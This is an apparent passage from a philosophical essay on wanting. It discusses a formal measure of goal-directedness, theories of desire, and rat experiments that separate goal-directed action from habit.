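Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the action, and *U*(*d*, *s*) is the action's expected utility. *q* is the probability that a predictor assigns to each action. The number *β* sets how strongly the predictor favors actions with higher utility. At 0 it gives every action the same probability, and at a large value it gives nearly all the probability to the best one. E averages over what the agent actually does. The logarithm is 0 for an action given probability 1, and becomes more negative as the probability falls. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because the predictor uses as few assumptions as possible about the agent beyond how much utility it achieves.

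In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor and sees cheese on its left or its right, each equally often. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 9 times in 10. The best predictor gives that choice a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a *β* of about 1.1. With natural logarithms, its average score is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.33. A predictor that assumes random choice scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

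| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score for the goal of getting cheese (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.37 |
| 8 times in 10 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The last row is correct. A mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable from the cheese as one that always takes it, and the best predictor simply uses a negative *β*. This is the same as Viktor's perverse reading. For anyone who dislikes this result, MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score of an agent that does worse than chance.

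A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. For the goal of being on the left, it scores 0.69 per choice. Regular behaviour therefore earns a high score only if it is regular with respect to the outcome in question. The score adds up over choices, so a mouse that achieves the goal in ten such choices can reach 6.9. The score measures how much evidence there is for a goal, not how strongly the mouse wants it.

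MacDermott and colleagues deal with the triviality problem by letting the utility function depend only on selected outcomes, such as who ends up with the cheese. If it could depend on the agent's own actions, any agent that never acts at random would get the highest possible score. The restriction prevents this, but someone has to choose which outcomes the utility function can depend on.

They tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a small grid to a target square, while wind sometimes pushes it towards a cliff. As they made the agent act at random more often, its score for reaching the target fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The score fell again, although the agent still acted optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for it. But when they searched over many possible utility functions,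 the best score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that covered only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the goal they had set.

### The empty maze and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that the measure gives odd results in simple cases. If the maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. They conclude that an agent would count as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

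The formula doesn't have this consequence. If nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, the predictor can do no better than chance, and the score is 0. MacDermott and colleagues proved this in general. Rajcic and Søgaard accept it in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviour there is equally directed at cheese. That is true, but it isn't a problem for a measure of evidence. A hungry mouse searching an empty maze provides no evidence by this measure, and MacDermott and colleagues state that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. An experimenter could put cheese back on some of the trials and see what the mouse does.

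The measure also gives the right result in two similar cases. A stone in the maze also scores 0, because it can't move. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the score is 0 as long as both routes count as the same outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard rightly say that an experimenter could also count the routes as different outcomes, so the score depends on how the experimenter models the case.

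Their point about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may be after that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. If cheddar is the only food it ever meets, all these goals get the same score. Offering cheddar on one side and brie on the other may eliminate one or two candidates, but there will always be finer ones. The simulated agent on the grid showed that the best-fitting goal can be narrower than the one the experimenters had in mind. So we can use the measure to compare proposed goals, but not to produce a complete and unique statement of what the mouse wants. Perhaps there is no such statement. Asha can't say whether her dog wants this walk or just a walk, and there may be nothing in the dog that settles it.

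Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, so that each mouse's best move depends on the other's. The calculations soon become too large to carry out. This limits where people can use the measure, as MacDermott and colleagues themselves expected, but it doesn't show that the score would be meaningless if someone could compute it.

MacDermott and colleagues also concede that an agent's score depends on the situations in which one observes it. Two almost identical agents can score very differently if one early choice takes them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an agent's true goals might be those that still predict its behaviour when circumstances change, but leave this to later work.

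Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside an agent can reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than guessing. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded, since very different internals can serve the same goal. The experiment gives little support for such a general claim, because the classifiers may have been too weak, as they admit, and sorting points into two groups is very different from seeking cheese.

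### Whether "attributed" means "unreal"

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score describes the relation between a system and the model that someone uses to study it. Abel and colleagues reach a similar view about agency in general. They argue that before we can decide whether something is an agent, we must decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They call these decisions together a reference frame. For example, the boundary of a person holding a stick may or may not include the stick, depending on what the person is doing. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future research.

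An observer has to choose what to measure, but that doesn't mean the observer decides the result. An unemployment rate depends on who counts as unemployed, and different countries could reasonably define that differently. Once statisticians have settled on a definition, they can still get the rate wrong. Similarly, someone has to choose cheese as the outcome before the mouse can have a score, but after that the mouse's behaviour determines whether the score is 0.37 or 0. Neither the score nor the unemployment rate is objective if "objective" means "independent of every choice about what to measure".

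The comparison with reference frames in physics only partly fits wants. A physicist can convert a train's speed measured from the platform into its speed measured from a moving car, so the two observers don't really disagree. Abel and colleagues offer no rule for converting one frame into another, and they say it is unclear how to choose between frames. If two observers disagree over whether Viktor wants the cake on the counter, they may not be describing the same fact from different frames.

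Observers attribute wants, but this does not show that the brain wants nothing. "The dog wants to go out" can be a better or worse description of the dog, and it can be false. An objector can accept this and still deny that the want causes anything. An engineer can use a lorry's centre of gravity to predict that the lorry will tip over, but the centre of gravity doesn't push it. Alexander took this view of his preference for dinner at six. If wants only summarise behaviour, Asha is right that her dog wants to go out, but the want doesn't cause him to go to the door.

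## Wanting as a state inside the agent

Many philosophers think that a want can cause behaviour, so that a dog goes to the door because he wants to go out. They treat a want as a state inside the agent, but they disagree about which state it is. Someone who wants a cup of tea will probably put the kettle on, find the thought of tea pleasant, keep coming back to it, and think that tea is a good idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts theories of desire mainly by which of these effects they treat as essential. A theory that requires very little may imply that a robot has wants, while one that requires a lot may imply that mice have none.

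### Trying to get

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". But Miriam can want tea while she is stuck in a meeting and not trying to get any. The simplest version of the theory therefore says that to desire something is to be *disposed* to act so as to bring it about, meaning that one would do so if nothing interfered. This definition is too broad, because a woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, and she doesn't want to.

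Robert Stalnaker and Michael Smith defend a version that includes belief. In their version, Miriam wants tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her some. If she thinks the kitchen has run out, she will go to the shop. The woman who stutters has no such disposition, because she wouldn't adopt a new way of stuttering if she learned that it worked.

This version explains how wants and beliefs combine to produce action. It also fits a contrast called *direction of fit*: beliefs are supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit our desires. Suppose Miriam believes there is milk in the fridge and also wants there to be. If she finds the fridge empty, she should give up the belief, but she can keep the want and buy some. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, say that philosophers usually explain this contrast in terms of action. They call the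 view that desires are motivational states the main dogma about desire, because philosophers often assume it and rarely defend it in detail. Direction of fit can't identify wants by itself, since a thermostat has something similar. Its reading changes to match the room, and its heater changes the room to match the setting.

The version with belief may still count some states as desires that aren't. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and gets so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Some action theorists answer that a desire is a state whose biological *function* is to produce what would satisfy it, and the player's belief about his serve has no such function.

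The simplest version of the theory implies that Alexander's robot wants to fire at whatever registers as blue. The version with belief probably implies that the robot wants nothing, because the program that controls the laser contains no beliefs about what firing achieves. A hungry rat wants food if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will lead to food. If it runs left in a maze only because the maze triggers that movement, the theory gives no reason to say that it wants food. Psychologists have experiments that distinguish these cases.

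### Radio Man

Warren Quinn (1993) imagined a man, now known as Radio Man, whose strange state disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, add that his actions are intentional. He will enter a room if he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. The action theory implies that he wants radios to be on, a conclusion many philosophers find hard to accept.

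Quinn wasn't sure whether Radio Man had a desire, but he felt sure that the state gave the man no reason to turn on a radio, not even a weak one. Smithies and Weiss use this to argue that Radio Man has no desire. They call a desire *basic* if the person doesn't hold it for any further reason, and they claim that every basic desire gives a person some reason to act. Radio Man has no such reason, so they conclude that he has no basic desire to turn on radios.

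The claim that every basic desire provides a reason is open to doubt. If a man feels a yen to drink a can of paint, Smithies and Weiss say that he has some reason to drink it, though a much weaker one than his reason not to make himself sick. Someone who finds this implausible can say instead that both he and Radio Man want to do something they have no reason to do. Michael Smith suggests that Radio Man lacks any liking for the result he is disposed to bring about. An action theorist could then say that Radio Man seems so odd because he has a want without the liking that usually accompanies it.

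Radio Man is a better test than Alexander's robot of whether something could pursue an outcome without wanting it. The robot keeps firing at a hologram, so it clearly isn't trying to reduce the amount of blue in the world. Radio Man would ignore a hologram of a radio once he knew what it was, and look for a real one. If he still wants nothing, then flexibly pursuing an outcome isn't enough for wanting it, and Asha's dog might want nothing either.

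The action theory also has trouble with wants that nobody can act on. Suppose Miriam's brother had an operation yesterday, and she wants it to have gone well. She knows that nothing she does now can affect how it went. An action theorist can call this a wish rather than a desire, or say that she would act if she came to believe that she could affect the past. But Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns against making the conditions that trigger a disposition too broad. If they are broad enough, everyone with a desire will count as having a matching disposition, and the theory will explain little about what desire is.

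### Pleasure

Miriam's want is easier to explain in terms of feeling, since she would be relieved to hear that the operation had gone well and upset to hear that it hadn't. On the pleasure theory, to want something to be true is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems true and displeased when it seems false. Radio Man has no such disposition, so he doesn't want radios to be on. Galen Strawson supports the theory by imagining creatures that can feel but have no disposition to act. They would still seem to want the things that would please them.

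Many philosophers think that pleasure is an effect of getting what one wants. If so, Miriam's want should help explain why good news pleases her. If her want were only a tendency to be pleased, it would explain very little, just as saying that a pill tends to put people to sleep explains little about why it does.

Smithies and Weiss argue that basic desires are feelings of attraction or aversion to a prospect, or dispositions to have such feelings. They appeal to attraction rather than enjoyment because a person can be drawn to something without enjoying it. A firefighter may feel that he must rescue a child from a burning building even if he expects that he will die and won't enjoy the rescue. A woman may feel drawn to retirement and then be bored by it.

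The robot wants nothing on either theory, because its program produces no feelings. On the pleasure theory, a hungry rat wants food if it is disposed to enjoy eating it, and there is evidence that rats enjoy tastes. If pleasure can be unconscious, as the book summary *Pleasure and Desire* claims, a pleasure theorist could say that a rat wants things without first showing that it is conscious.

### Seeing something as good

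T. M. Scanlon thinks that Radio Man seems bizarre because he sees nothing good about radios being on. Philosophers call the view that to want something is to see it as good in some way the "guise of the good". Scanlon's own account is based on reasons, and holds that someone desires something if her attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. Miriam can see good in her brother's operation having gone well, so these views allow for wants about the past.

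The simplest version says that to desire something is to believe that it is good. David Lewis raised a technical objection to the related claim that a rational person is motivated to make something true to the extent that she believes it is good. He showed that this claim leads to inconsistencies in a standard form of decision theory, because rational people revise beliefs and desires in different ways. Other philosophers have tried to restate the claim to avoid his result.

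*Desire and What It's Rational to Do* (Shaw 2021) gives a more ordinary counterexample. A man who loves chocolate wants a slice of rather dry cake because of its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and cancel any pleasure, and tells him so. He no longer believes he has any reason to eat the cake, but he still feels inclined to when he looks at the coating. Alex Gregory, who thinks desires are beliefs about reasons, discusses a similar case of a heroin addict and calls the remaining inclination a compulsion or drive. Shaw replies that it looks like special pleading to deny that the man's inclination is a desire just because it resists his judgment. That seems right, since most people would say he still wants the cake.

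Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid this problem by comparing desire to perception. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, the cake can appear good to a man who believes there is nothing good about eating it.

Hungry rats are a problem for both versions. A rat seems to want food, but it probably has no concept of goodness, and it is unclear whether anything could appear good to it. Shaw raises a similar problem about young children, who want ice cream before they can think about reasons. A defender could say that food appears good to the rat if the rat feels drawn to it, but then the theory is hard to distinguish from the one about feelings of attraction. The robot sees nothing as good. It compares a blue value with a threshold, and if that counted as seeing something as good, a thermostat would see warmth as good too.

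### Wanting as a capacity to drive learning

Fred Dretske proposed that an animal's desires determine which outcomes drive its learning. Timothy Schroeder turned this into a full theory of desire in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it further with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire*. They treat intrinsic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake, as brain states that commonly cause impulses to act but needn't do so. On their theory, Miriam intrinsically wants her brother to be well if her brain treats his being well as a reward. A "reward" here is anything that triggers a certain kind of learning, in which an animal becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to the reward.

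They reach this view by treating desire as a *natural kind*, a category that exists in nature and whose make-up scientists can discover. People recognised gold, for example, by its colour and weight long before they knew about atoms, but its atoms are what make it gold. The method for desire has three steps.

1. List what desires typically do, such as cause action and pleasure and direct attention.
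2. Find out what in the brain causes these effects.
3. If it is a single kind of system, identify desires with states of that system.

Schroeder concludes that the brain's reward system produces the effects on the list, but this approach leaves open whether brains have desires at all. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, says that scientists should stop using a term if it turns out to cover two different kinds, as "jade" covers two different minerals. If unrelated systems produced the effects on the list, the conclusion that brains want nothing might be right, but for a reason unrelated to consistency.

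As Pober describes it, the reward system continually estimates how much reward the animal is receiving now and how much it can expect a moment later. It learns from the difference between the two:

error = reward received − reward expected.

Pober describes an experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues (1992) in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. If the juice is worth 1, a monkey that expects nothing and gets juice has an error of +1, so it becomes more likely to press the left lever again. Once it has learned the task, it expects 1 and gets 1, so the juice produces no error. The learning signal now comes when the light blinks, because the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1.

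A desire is a lasting arrangement in the brain, not a burst of this signal. Because of this arrangement, thinking of or perceiving the desired thing would contribute to the signal. Pober compares it to a light bulb wired to a switch, which is still there when the light is off. So Miriam can want her brother's operation to have gone well even while she is asleep.

Schroeder locates the reward system in a circuit deep in the brain that uses dopamine as its main chemical messenger. Other mammals have this circuit too, so if he is right, rats and dogs have desires in the same sense that people do. On his view, an animal can have desires without having a concept of goodness, and researchers can attribute desires to it without knowing what it feels.

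On this theory, Alexander's robot wants nothing, because its program stays the same whatever happens when it fires its laser. Suppose an engineer added a routine that made the robot more likely to repeat whatever it had done just before its camera registered less blue. If the camera reading counts as representing the scene, the robot would want to see less blue, and it would still want this if its laser broke. But if the learning routine failed after years of training, the want would disappear at once, even though the robot went on behaving as before. This is an odd result, because the learning no longer affects what the robot does.

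Arpaly and Schroeder deny that Radio Man wants radios to be on, since a disposition to act isn't enough for wanting. Pober mentions an otherwise identical Radio Man whose reward system gives the right signal when he turns on a radio. Their theory seems to imply that this man does want radios to be on. But anyone who thought the original lacked this desire because he saw nothing good in what he did will probably think the modified man lacks it too.

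### Objections to the reward theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main objection is that Schroeder's theory separates desire from everything we associate with it. A creature that could represent things and learn, but could not move or feel, might want sunny days without being pleased by them. Schroeder can reply that action and feeling help us find desires but don't define them, just as colour helps us find gold but doesn't define it. This is a good reply if desire is a natural kind, but an opponent can treat the odd result as evidence that it isn't one.

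The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* argues that he conflates two senses of "reward". Psychologists use the word for whatever strengthens behaviour, while in ordinary use a reward is something a person has earned or consciously worked for, such as a bonus. Schroeder argues that since learning theory explains what rewards are, and a reward is something one desires, learning theory can also explain what desire is. The review objects that learning theory is about rewards in the psychologist's sense, whereas the link with desire holds in the ordinary sense. This undermines one of Schroeder's arguments, but he could still rely on his claim that the reward system is the common cause of desire's usual effects.

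Schroeder argues that a rat wants food only as a means, because its interest in food comes and goes with its appetite. The rat wants the food in order to keep its blood sugar, salt and so on at target levels, which the brain's hypothalamus monitors, and it wants those levels for their own sake. The review calls it a stretch to say that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants only those levels for their own sake. Schroeder also holds that people keep their standing desires under anaesthetic, so he seems committed to saying that a man under anaesthetic does want his blood sugar at a certain level after all.

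Some of the neuroscience is also disputed. The review points out that dopamine signals also reflect novelty and uncertainty, and that about 14 per cent of dopamine cells in the midbrain respond to unpleasant events such as pain. According to Pober, some neuroscientists doubt that the circuit Schroeder picked out computes reward at all. Pober therefore defines the system by what it does and leaves open which cells do it. If that approach is right, finding the same circuit in rats wouldn't be enough to show that they have desires. Researchers would have to show that some part of a rat's brain does the same job.

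Pober accepts the general approach but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state of the system. He imagines Marge, who finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries some out of politeness, and loves them. He also imagines Homer, who buys a kind of chocolate bar he loved as a child. Homer's mouth waters, but when he bites into the bar, he finds it far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Marge wanted frog legs all along and that Homer didn't want the bar. Its defenders can say that Marge wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Pober finds it more natural to say that Homer did want the bar, and that Marge wanted frog legs only after she tried them.

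Pober proposes that to want something is for the reward system to *expect* it to be rewarding. His main argument is that a want has to move people before they get the thing, while the part of the system that registers received reward responds only once they have it. He also differs from Arpaly and Schroeder about addiction, in which the system expects more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Pober counts this inflated expectation as part of how much the addict wants the drug, while Arpaly and Schroeder say that it adds a force beyond what the addict wants.

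Arpaly and Schroeder rejected the idea that wants are expectations, because expectations, unlike wants, can be true or false. Pober replies that direction of fit depends on what a person should do with a state, not on what the state represents. Miriam can both predict and want sunshine tomorrow. If she wakes to grey skies, she should drop the prediction, but she would still change the weather if she could.

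This doesn't fully answer them, because the reward system does lower its predictions when they prove wrong. After a few more disappointing bars, Homer's system will predict less reward from them, as a good predictor should. Pober could answer, probably correctly, that Homer will also want the bars less.

### Whether these theories require a ranking

None of these theories defines a want by its place in a ranking. Miriam can be disposed both to get up for tea and to stay in bed, and she can look forward to both and see some good in both. Her reward system can treat both as rewards. Smithies and Weiss compare basic desires to perceptions, which can conflict without making anyone irrational. In their view, Miriam needs to resolve the conflict between her desires only when she forms an intention.

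Many philosophers also think that desires have strengths. On the usual account, Miriam wants tea more than coffee if she would choose tea when she couldn't have both. Any two of her desires can be compared this way, but she might still choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. Decision theorists can calculate numerical strengths from a large set of such comparisons, but only if the person is at least minimally rational. Their result doesn't show that someone whose comparisons form a circle has no desires.

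The theories don't require wants to last long either. Miriam's disposition to get tea may be gone in ten minutes. The reward theory identifies wants with fairly durable arrangements in the brain, but learning can change them. The theory also allows a want to be steadier than the behaviour it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a child to do well and is more inclined to help her when in a good mood or wide awake. The strength of that want need not change with mood or alertness. So even if a mammal's choices fit no stable ranking, as step 2 of the objection claims, its wants may be more stable than its choices.

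Theories that combine several of these features come closest to requiring consistency. Some of them, following Davidson, treat a desire as a state of the whole animal and require an interpreter to assume that the animal generally takes the means to its ends. The man who wants a cigarette and also wants to quit can meet this requirement by buying both cigarettes and nicotine patches. None of these theories clearly implies Step 1 of the objection, that wanting requires a consistent, stable ranking, so defenders of Step 1 need a separate argument for it.

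## Acting for a goal and acting from habit

A rat that gets food by pressing a lever may be pressing to get the food, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the movement. The two cases look the same as long as pressing keeps producing food. The difference matters for step 3 of the objection, which explains choices by the procedures the brain runs. The brain runs a procedure in both cases, but some part of that procedure works as a goal only when the rat is pressing to get the food.

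### Two criteria

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine developed two criteria for telling these cases apart. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls them the belief criterion and the desire criterion. The rat meets the belief criterion if it presses because pressing makes food arrive, so it would press less if pressing no longer affected whether food arrived. It meets the desire criterion if it presses because it currently values the food, so it would press less if the food lost its appeal. An action that meets both criteria is goal-directed. A habit is an action that a situation triggers whether or not the animal still values the result.

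"Belief" and "desire" need not imply language here. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes belief-like representations, which define how probable states of the world are, and desire-like representations, which define how valuable those states are. Someone who agrees with Davidson that only speakers have beliefs can still ask whether a rat has both kinds of representation.

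### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, tested the desire criterion on hungry rats. Their experiment had three stages.

1. *Training.* The rats pressed a lever for one kind of food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets. They also got the other kind free, whatever they did.
2. *Devaluation.* The experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, until they refused it. For half the rats this was the food they had worked for, and for the other half it was the free food.
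3. *Test.* The experimenters put the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The rats that had turned against the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats that had turned against the free food.

Each part of the design rules out a simpler explanation. If the lever had been present during the illness, the rats might have learned to avoid the lever itself. If the test had included food, a rat could have pressed out of habit, tasted something disgusting and pressed less afterwards through ordinary trial and error. Without food, a rat can learn to press less only by combining two things it learned on separate occasions: that pressing produces these pellets, and that these pellets are now nasty.

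The control group had also been ill, so the difference between the groups can't be due to illness making rats sluggish or putting them off the whole apparatus. Adams and Dickinson later let the rats work for the foods again and confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Experimenters still use much the same method. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats had access to 15 grams of sugar pellets for half an hour on each of three days, and then got an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After the test without food, the rats had a session with food, to check that they would press less once the pellets they disliked began to arrive. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, from 2025, every rat became ill after one food and got a harmless injection after another, so each rat could serve as its own control.

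Skinner explained acts by their past consequences. The 1981 result is hard to explain this way, because pressing the lever had the same past consequences in both groups. The illness followed eating, when there was no lever to press. A behaviourist can count the illness as part of the rat's history, but still has to explain how an event that never followed a press could reduce pressing. The obvious explanation is that the rat retained some information about what pressing produces.

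The experiment also shows that the rats weren't pressing just for food of any kind, because an aversion to the pellets reduced their pressing more than an aversion to the other food did. Making rats averse to one food at a time can therefore distinguish goals that look the same in ordinary pressing, such as getting these pellets and getting food in general.

### Breaking the link between press and food

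To test the belief criterion, experimenters keep the food as appealing as before but make pressing pointless. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes a 1980 experiment by Hammond. Rats had a fixed chance of getting food for the first press in each second. Hammond then gave them the same chance of food at the end of any second in which they hadn't pressed. Pressing no longer increased the amount of food, and the rats largely stopped pressing.

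This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the free food kept the rats busy eating. Balleine and Dickinson avoided the problem in 1998 by using two foods. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for one of them, with a 1 in 20 chance of getting it on each press. The experimenters then added free food, with a 1 in 20 chance in every second without a press. Some rats got the same food they were pressing for, and others got the other food. The second group pressed more. Both groups had the same chance of free food, so the time spent eating is unlikely to explain the difference. Pressing still got the second group more of a particular food, but it gained the first group nothing.

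### How a press becomes a habit

Rats do not always pass the devaluation test. Adams found in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less once they no longer liked the food, but rats trained with 500 pressed about as much as if they still liked it. Dickinson concluded in 1985 that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the animal's training.

The reward schedule seems to matter as well as repetition. The earliest devaluation experiments, in the 1970s, all failed to find goal-directed pressing. According to Perez and Dickinson, they had used *interval schedules*, on which food becomes available only after some time has passed, like nectar in a flower that refills. Adams and Dickinson used a *ratio schedule*, on which every press has the same chance of producing food.

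The two schedules differ in how much faster pressing pays. Let *B* be presses per minute and *Y* pellets per minute. On a ratio schedule, *Y* = *nB*, where *n* is the chance that a press pays. On an interval schedule, a common approximation is

*Y* = *B* / (*tB* + *a*),

where *t* is the average wait in minutes and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose *n* is 1/11, *t* is half a minute and *a* is 1. A rat that presses 20 times a minute gets about 1.8 pellets a minute on either schedule. If it doubles its effort, it gets 3.6 on the ratio schedule but only 1.9 on the interval schedule. It therefore has much less opportunity to notice that its pressing matters.

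In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues matched rats on the two schedules so that each press was equally likely to produce food. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats on the ratio schedule. Dickinson proposed that a rat presses for the food only while it experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. Long training can remove that experience even on a ratio schedule, because a practised rat presses so steadily that there is little variation to learn from.

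This explanation also fits an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson (2010), which used interval schedules but gave some rats two levers that produced different foods. These rats passed the devaluation test, even when only one lever was present during it. By moving between the levers, a rat regularly finds out what happens when it isn't pressing one of them. The explanation fits other findings less well, such as an experiment cited by Perez and Dickinson in which rats remained goal-directed through 20 sessions on an interval schedule. Animals outside laboratories usually have more than one thing to do, so single-lever experiments may well exaggerate how easily a mammal's actions turn into habits.

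A single press can also be partly goal-directed and partly habitual. Perez and Dickinson write the total strength of the tendency to press as

*Ig* + *h*.

Here *g* is the strength of the goal-directed part and *h* is the strength of the habit. *I* is 1 if the rat values the food and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose *g* is 0.4 and *h* is 0.3. Spoiling the food reduces the total from 0.7 to 0.3, so the rat presses less but doesn't stop. In the 1983 experiment, the ratio-trained rats fell to about the level of the interval-trained rats after devaluation, as expected if both groups had the same habit and only the ratio-trained group also had a goal-directed part. If this model is right, a rat may press both from habit and because it wants the food.

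### A preference that outlived its object

Habits make choices an unreliable guide to what an animal currently values. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats given a choice between a lever for cocaine and a lever for water sweetened with saccharin chose cocaine about 27 per cent of the time. The experimenters then made some of the rats ill after they drank saccharin on three days, and these rats' saccharin intake fell from 26.9 to 4.3 millilitres. In a test where neither lever gave a reward, they still pressed the saccharin lever more than the cocaine lever, just as rats without the aversion did.

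An economist who saw only these rats' choices would have concluded that they steadily preferred saccharin, although they would now barely drink it. Their choices fitted a consistent ranking very well, but the ranking no longer served anything they valued. Orderly choices are therefore poor evidence of wanting. This leaves open whether wanting requires a consistent ranking, as step 1 of the objection assumes.

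### Planning and stored values

Computer scientists have described two procedures that would produce these two kinds of behaviour. Both come from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards. Perez and Dickinson trace their use in this debate to work by Daw and colleagues in 2005. A *model-based* agent learns what each action leads to and how good each result is, and works out the best action when it has to choose. A *model-free* agent stores one number, also called a cached value, for each action in each situation. This number is a running average of the reward that followed the action, and the agent picks the action with the highest number.

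Suppose a rat can press a lever for pellets or pull a chain for sugar water. Each action works half the time. Pellets are worth 4 to the rat and sugar water is worth 3. After long experience, both procedures give the lever a value of 2 and the chain a value of 1.5. Then, in another cage, the rat gets ill from the pellets and learns they are worth 0.

| | Lever | Chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
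| Model-based, before | ½ × 4 = 2 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | Lever |
| Model-based, after | ½ × 0 = 0 | ½ × 3 = 1.5 | Chain |
| Model-free, before | 2 | 1.5 | Lever |
| Model-free, after | 2 | 1.5 | Lever |

The model-free rat can't use what it has learned about the pellets, because the number it stores for the lever doesn't include what the reward was. It has to press the lever again and get no reward before the number falls. If each press moves the number a tenth of the way towards what the rat receives, three presses without reward take it from 2 to 1.8, then 1.62, then 1.46, and the rat switches to the chain. But the same would happen to a model-free rat that still wanted pellets, since the test delivers no food to either rat. Experimenters therefore compare two groups instead of only watching whether pressing declines.

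Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain has both procedures and relies on whichever is less uncertain at the time. Planning makes good use of a little experience, while a running average needs a lot of experience to become accurate but is then quick to use and takes little computation. That would explain why habits tend to appear late in training. It doesn't explain why ratio and interval schedules have different effects, and Perez and Dickinson think the theory needs significant changes to do so. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* is more critical and argues that there is no coherent theory of how the two systems work and interact.

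Miller and colleagues (2019) proposed that habits involve no values. In their model, performing an action in a situation directly strengthens the tendency to perform it there again, whether or not anything good follows. The model reproduces both the failures to respond to devaluation and people's tendency to repeat earlier choices in repeated-choice tasks. Perez and Dickinson object that the model captures the difference between the schedules only by adding arbitrary assumptions.

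The objection depends partly on which account of habit is right. A model-free agent at least ranks its actions by how much reward they have brought, even though it does not keep track of what the rewards were. A creature with only Miller's kind of habit would not rank its actions at all, and Alexander's term "behaviour-executor" would fit it well. But Miller and colleagues describe such habits as one part of action control, alongside a goal-directed part.

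### A rat has to taste the change

The worked example assumes that the rat already knows the pellets are worthless, but rats may have to learn this by eating them. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar water in a single session and then became ill. When the rats next had access to the lever, they pressed it less only if they had tasted the sugar water again since becoming ill. Balleine and Dickinson call this *incentive learning*. On their account, the illness changes how the sugar water will taste to the rat, but the rat discovers this only when it next drinks some.

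Hunger can work the same way. Balleine found in 1992 that rats trained to press a lever for a new food while full did not press more when hungry, unless they had already eaten that food while hungry. A rat that has never eaten the food while hungry has no experience of how good it is then. Not every response requires this incentive learning. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* compares these results with a different experiment, using salt, in which rats' behaviour changed almost at once.

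Robert Rescorla reported results that seemed to contradict the theory. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another, and became ill once after eating one of the foods. They then did less of whatever had produced that food, without having tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. In their own earlier apparatus, but not in Rescorla's, rats had to push open a panel to reach the food after pressing the lever. Illness reduced the panel-pushing straight away.

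To test this, they trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. In one session, the sequence earned sugar water. Eight rats got an injection that made them ill right after the session, and the other eight got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, both groups performed the first action about equally often, but the rats injected right after the session performed the second action less. In another experiment, all the rats became ill straight away, and half of them then tasted the sugar again. Tasting it reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

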